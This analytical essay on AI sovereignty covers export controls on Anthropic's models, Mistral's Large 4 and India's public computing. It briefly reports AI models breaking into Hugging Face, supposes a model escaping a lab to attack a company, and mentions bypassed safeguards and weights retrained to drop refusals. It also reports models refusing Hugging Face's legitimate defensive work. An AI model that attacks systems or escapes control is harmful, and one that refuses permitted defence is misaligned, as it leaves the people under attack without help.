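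Macron is poorly placed to complain, since he used both his own Paris summit and much of his New Delhi speech to attract investors.

### The EU's search for a global agreement

The Commission resumed its search for a global AI agreement after the American midterm elections. Ursula von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. Henna Virkkunen said that Brussels was pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. She argued mainly that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

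This is a good argument for sharing information quickly. If a model escapes from a laboratory in California and attacks a company in Bangalore, Indian officials need to know what the model can do, whether or not India has a law like the AI Act. The argument is weaker for common rules on what developers must do before releasing a model, which governments would have to agree on in far more detail.

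Each of the three routes has a drawback. The G7 is small enough to reach agreement, but India is only a guest, China is absent and the United States will chair it in 2027. The G20 includes all three countries. The United States chaired it in 2026, and Britain, which has its own AI security institute, takes over for 2027. Every country has a say at the UN, which makes an agreement more legitimate but slower to reach and easier to water down.

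Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, through which the G20 countries coordinate their financial regulators without binding them. The civil society groups' open letter to EU leaders, which asked for full enforcement of the AI Act, also urged the EU to support Canada's plan. Such a board might suit India better than a treaty, because each country could keep its own laws while regulators compared incidents and test results.

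India will probably want something in return. Europe shares Modi's wish for common standards, but at Evian he also asked for access to advanced models. The EU can offer India a large market and experience in regulation, but it cannot promise access to the strongest models because American companies own them.

Geneva will host the next summit in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates the one after that in 2028. Switzerland, which announced its plans in New Delhi, is outside the EU and combines the two approaches. In February 2025 its government decided to join the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI and human rights, but to change Swiss law mostly sector by sector, as India does. The Geneva organisers will have to choose between repeating India's formula, which attracted 91 endorsements by requiring nothing of those who endorsed it, and seeking firmer commitments from fewer countries.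 India's choice will be easier to predict once Vaishnaw publishes his consultation paper.

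## The warning about concentrated AI power

A few American companies own the advanced models that Modi asked for at Evian. Macron had objected to that kind of dependence in New Delhi, where he said that "big tech got even bigger" and that hegemony was not inevitable. In June 2026 the US government provided an example when it ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two strongest models. The order did not apply to the alternatives Macron had praised, the French company Mistral and India's public AI programme. But neither has models as strong as the ones foreigners lost, and both depend on American chips.

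### What Macron, Guterres and Modi argued

Macron began with the concentration of AI power, saying that chips "are now directly translated in geopolitical and macroeconomic terms", according to The Statesman. He then argued that smaller countries could still compete because "the smartest AI is not the most expensive", as Digital Watch reports. In his view, what matters is who builds AI and for what purpose. He cited Mistral and India's small models as proof, and said no country had to be only a market for foreign models.

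His point about cost holds only for some uses. A cheap model that reads crop prices aloud in a farmer's dialect can be more useful in Bihar than the best model. But if attackers use the best model against a power company, a cheaper model that misses half the flaws in the company's software does little to protect it.

Guterres was thinking of countries with no AI industry. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he warned against leaving AI to "the whims of a few billionaires" and said that without investment many countries would be "logged out of the AI age". He asked for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true of Alphabet. Mistral raised about the same amount from investors in September.

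Modi proposed openness as the answer to concentrated AI power. In the speech published by the Indian Prime Minister's Office, he said that some countries and companies treat AI as a "strategic asset" and develop it in secret, whereas India believes that AI helps the world only when people share it. He also said that data belongs to those who generate it. Open code lets people study a model, but they still need chips to run it, and chips are the scarcest input.

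### From chips to users' data

An AI service depends on several layers of supply, and a few companies dominate each of them.

Nvidia designs most of the processors that train large models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A rival needs a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars, and must also persuade engineers to abandon software they have written for Nvidia's chips since 2007. Europe's one strong position in chips is the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits.

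The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and Europe had about 4 per cent in early 2025. The biggest cluster that Pilz and colleagues studied, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, and its hardware was worth about $7 billion.

Few organisations can pay for such a cluster, so few can train the most capable models. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models on a common index. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, the best closed model led the best downloadable one by 26 points in late October. Artificial Analysis put the gap at 3 to 12 points, but it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an open model. Kimi's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it, were not public at the time, which makes the two estimates harder to compare.

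Most businesses rent computing power from cloud providers instead of buying it. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent of the European cloud market in 2025, and European providers about 15 per cent. A company that already keeps its files with Microsoft will find it easiest to buy AI there too, and moving everything elsewhere can take its engineers months.

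According to Kratsios's figures, more than 750 million people outside the United States use the leading American AI platforms. Developers learn from these users' questions where a model fails, and use their subscription fees to help pay for the next computing cluster. Storing users' data in Europe gives limited protection, because American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

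Strength in one layer helps a company in the next. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres, trains its own models and reaches billions of people through its search engine and phones. A newcomer with a better model still has to rent or buy nearly everything else, often from a competitor.

### The order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. In *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic's Fable 5*, Nachez calls the order the first known use of export controls on a large language model. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, as Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*.

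The administration cited national security without giving details. According to a news story on the Grenada Chronicle website, Anthropic thought officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Two days later, in Nice, Macron said that "in recent days" he had seen a "temptation to close up the AI models" and make them "a power tool". The Tribune's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI* (2026) quotes the passage, in which he names no company or government. The timing suggests he meant the American order rather than secretive companies, and AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) shows that Anthropic had not chosen to withdraw its models. At the G7 summit on 17 June, Macron spoke explicitly about the order, calling it a "wake-up call" about AI's dangers but describing the limits as a "bad thing" and the reaction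 as in some regards "strictly nationalist", the Grenada Chronicle story reports.

In Nice, Macron had praised open models "for the greater good", but at Evian he sought a narrower arrangement. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he discussed with G7 leaders and technology executives how "trusted partners" could use the most advanced models. This might have helped France, but Washington would have decided whom to trust, and the poorer countries Guterres had mentioned would probably have been left out.

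Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, and Jordan Bardella of the far right called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned that cutting off foreign users was becoming normal. Szczepanski (2026) wrote in *Fable 5* that Europe had plenty of plans and rhetoric but lacked the technological results that would free it from decisions made elsewhere.

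The suspension lasted nearly three weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). It probably did little direct damage, because the models had been public for only a few days and few businesses could have built anything on them. The same order against a model that banks and hospitals had used for two years would be far more serious.

A supplier's rules can also prevent a customer from getting help. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the site's staff asked Anthropic's models to help with the defence. The models refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, Nolan reports, and the staff switched from the American company's models to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

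### What people mean by sovereign AI

Everyone in this debate favours sovereignty, partly because the word can mean several things. Chan reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it requires "unhindered access to AI". By that standard, a country could be sovereign while owning nothing, provided nobody could cut off its access. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* defines sovereignty from a customer's side as keeping data inside the organisation and being able to control and change the model, use private computing power and inspect the finished system. Modi's version concerns data ownership.

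Governments can also seek control over their own companies. The French AI and Digital Council finds the American approach paradoxically close to the Chinese one. It cites an executive order of 2 June in which the US government asks American developers to give it their latest models 30 days before release.

A more practical test is what would stop working, and how soon, if a foreign supplier or its government ended the relationship. A model that runs on the supplier's computers can stop within hours, as Fable 5 did, and so can a rented cloud service. A model that a hospital has downloaded keeps running on the hospital's own machines, whoever made it. Chips that a company already owns also keep working, but without new ones the company falls behind over the following years. Even the United States depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. France and India cannot become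 completely self-sufficient either, but they can still choose dependencies whose loss would harm them gradually rather than immediately.

### Mistral

Macron valued Mistral at €12 billion in February. In September the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral calls the fundraising the largest share sale ever by a European technology company. It says it works with more than 125 large businesses, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC.

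Its owners come from three continents. South Korea's Samsung led the September round, joined by investors including ASML, the French state bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. The American investors were Nvidia, BlackRock and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm where Sriram Krishnan used to work. Shareholders like these cannot normally switch off a model, but Nvidia has more influence because it also supplies the chips.

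#### How it trained Large 4

Mistral's largest model, Large 4, has about a trillion parameters. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. The cluster draws 10 megawatts, which Pierre Stock, the company's vice-president of science, described to Nolan as "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Colossus drew 300 megawatts in March 2025.

One way to manage with so few chips is a design called mixture of experts. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, explains that Large 4 contains 128 specialised parts, or "experts", and sends each token through only four of them, plus one that every token uses. Each token therefore uses about 49 billion parameters, roughly a twentieth of the total. This lets the model store a great deal of knowledge without the computation needed to use all of it for every word.

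#### How good it is

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of how well AI agents complete programming tasks, Large 4 scored 41 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. Three more weeks of training had raised Large 4's score from the 28 per cent its preview version got in early October. Nolan takes the scores for Large 4 from Mistral, whose figures also put it level with GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that many had considered the best open one, while using 47 per cent fewer tokens per task.

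The preview of Large 4 did less well in outside tests of general ability. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that it was the best model from outside the United States and China, but trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. It scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's index. Later that month, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index so that 60 per cent of the tests were private or had secret answers, and Le Fil IA reports that Large 4 fell to 25 while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Eleven other models with published or promised weights also lost 12 to 16 points. These models may have lost points because they had learned too much from the public tests, though the new questions may also cover skills that their developers had neglected. Maier notes that the finished version of Large 4 scored 26, placing tenth out of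 23.

Mistral's best result is in cybersecurity. Large 4 scored 82 per cent, higher than any other model, on a test that involves reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task, so the result reflects their rules as much as Mistral's skill. Even so, a model that will do this work is more useful to a company under attack than a more capable one that refuses.

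#### What customers can do with it

Large 4 is an open-weight model, so customers can download it. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries mainly ask for "business continuity" because they fear losing access to closed models. Once the weights are public, he said, nobody can cut those customers off. He also warned that Chinese models might fall under export controls or carry hidden behaviour that leaks a company's secrets. The risk of hidden behaviour deserves attention, but export controls would affect only future Chinese models, since China cannot recall weights that a company has already downloaded.

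Running Large 4 takes serious equipment. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it occupies about 525 gigabytes:

1.05 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 525 billion bytes

That would fill seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before the model processes any input. A large hospital could afford this, but a village clinic would have to rent access to the model, and Mistral has kept some control over who can offer that access. Maier explains that any company offering Large 4 as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral.

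Releasing a model's weights also spreads dangerous abilities. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests in cybersecurity tests, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Nobody can then switch the model off, including governments that wanted it for that reason.

### India's small models and public computing

India's programme responds to a shortage of chips. The government offers start-ups and researchers about 38,000 processors at low hourly rates. Private Indian data centre companies own the hardware, and the state pays part of the rent. At the summit, the government announced more than 20,000 additional processors. The chips come from foreign designers, mostly Nvidia.

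The pool is ten times the size of the cluster that trained Large 4, although many users share it and many of the chips are older. India could therefore train a much bigger model than it has if it reserved enough of the pool for one developer, but it has chosen to divide most of the capacity among many users. This is a sensible way for a country with thousands of start-ups to limit concentration at home, though it makes a rival to the American laboratories less likely.

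Macron said India had chosen small models that run on a smartphone. The main models launched at the summit were bigger than that:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Memory at four bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Param2 | BharatGen, with government backing | 17 billion | About 9 gigabytes |
| Sarvam's smaller model | Sarvam AI | 30 billion | About 15 gigabytes |
| Sarvam's larger model | Sarvam AI | 105 billion | About 53 gigabytes |

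Even Param2 would take up all or most of an ordinary phone's memory, though it would run on a good graphics card. Sarvam's larger model is suited to a data centre. Param2 covers 22 Indian languages and handles images as well as text, and Sarvam also released speech models. Modi said three Indian companies had launched models or apps during the week.

Terminal-Bench would be a poor way to judge these models. They are useful if they understand a farmer in Odisha better than ChatGPT does. If so, India has an alternative for public services and everyday questions, but there are few independent results on this. To defend a bank's software, India will still want the models Modi asked for at Evian.

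### Which layers each one controls

| Layer | Mistral | India |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buys them from Nvidia | Mostly uses Nvidia's |
| Data centres | Runs its own in Europe | Indian companies run those in the public pool; foreign companies are building others |
| Models | Trains its own | Sarvam and BharatGen train their own |
| Cloud | Sells its own service | Subsidised public pool, alongside American providers |
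| Users' data | Stays with customers who run the model themselves | Stays in India when people use local services, but many use American chatbots |

Mistral has gone further in cloud services than its size would suggest. In February Macron mentioned its new data centre in Sweden and its purchase of the start-up Koyeb, which he said would help to build "an actual European AI cloud". Mistral promises to run one version of Large 4 in Europe without relying on other digital service providers. Neither Mistral nor India has an alternative to Nvidia's chips (first row of the table). If Washington blocked sales of the chips to them, both could keep running their existing models but would struggle to train competitive successors.

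### Sovereignty with foreign money

*France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the pitch in its headline as "built on other people's billions". Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX have promised much of the money for French data centres. India is in a similar position. Modi secured $48 billion from Amazon after meeting its chief executive, according to *Macron and Modi court tech CEOs in AI infrastructure race* (Stan, 2026). In New Delhi, Macron called the Emirati investment "intelligent convergence" and denied that it was dependency.

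Macron has a point about where data centres are built. A data centre in Fouju is under French law, and an investor who falls out with the French government cannot move it to Abu Dhabi. But the owner chooses which companies use it. French companies lead only a small share of the planned capacity, so France could end up supplying land and nuclear electricity to American laboratories, which would bring jobs and tax revenue but very little independence.

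Amazon's money creates a closer tie than SoftBank's because Amazon is one of the dominant cloud providers. It will own the servers in its Indian data centres, write the software and hold the customers' accounts. An Indian start-up that builds its product there gets good computing power close to home, but leaving Amazon becomes harder each year.

### National champions

Mistral could also become a concentration of AI power itself. It raised about two thirds of the money that went to French AI start-ups in 2025. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund then co-led the September round. The Commission's AI Office supervises Mistral under the AI Act, so the Commission now has a financial interest in a company it may have to fine. A private firm, EQT, manages the fund, which creates some distance, but American officials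 who accuse Europe of favouring its own companies will still find the arrangement useful as evidence.

Mistral also sells models, computing power and finished products together, which is how the American companies keep their customers. It says that its clients are never locked in. This is more credible than the same promise from a closed laboratory, because Mistral publishes its weights and a client that leaves can keep the model and run it elsewhere. That protection lasts only as long as Mistral keeps publishing its best models, and its investors may one day want it to stop. Competition authorities would be wise to watch large European AI companies as closely as their American rivals.

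### Whether heavy rules favour large firms

If regulation strengthens the biggest companies, Macron's defence of European rules undermines his warning about concentration. Kratsios made this argument in New Delhi. The early effects of the GDPR partly support him, since Google gained market share at first, but the market later recovered.

For developers of large models, hardware is a much bigger expense than complying with the AI Act, so abolishing the Act would save a new competitor comparatively little. The hardware in Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip. At that price, the cluster behind Large 4 would have cost around $130 million. A team of 20 lawyers and engineers working full-time on compliance might cost €3 million a year.

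The rules are less kind to Mistral in one respect. The Act's strictest duties for models begin at 10^25 training operations. If each of Mistral's chips manages 1,000 trillion useful operations a second, the cluster passes that threshold in about a month:

3,800 × 10^15 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10^25

Mistral would then have the same duties as OpenAI, with far less revenue to pay for them. It may also lose the exemption from documentation duties that the Act gives to open-source models, because its licence restricts companies that want to offer Large 4 as a service.

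The argument is stronger for small companies that build products on other people's models. They don't have to buy a computing cluster, so compliance takes up a larger share of their budgets. Europe's Digital Markets Act has the opposite effect because it binds only the largest platforms. It is a better tool than the AI Act against the concentration Macron described, and the European law Washington has fought hardest.
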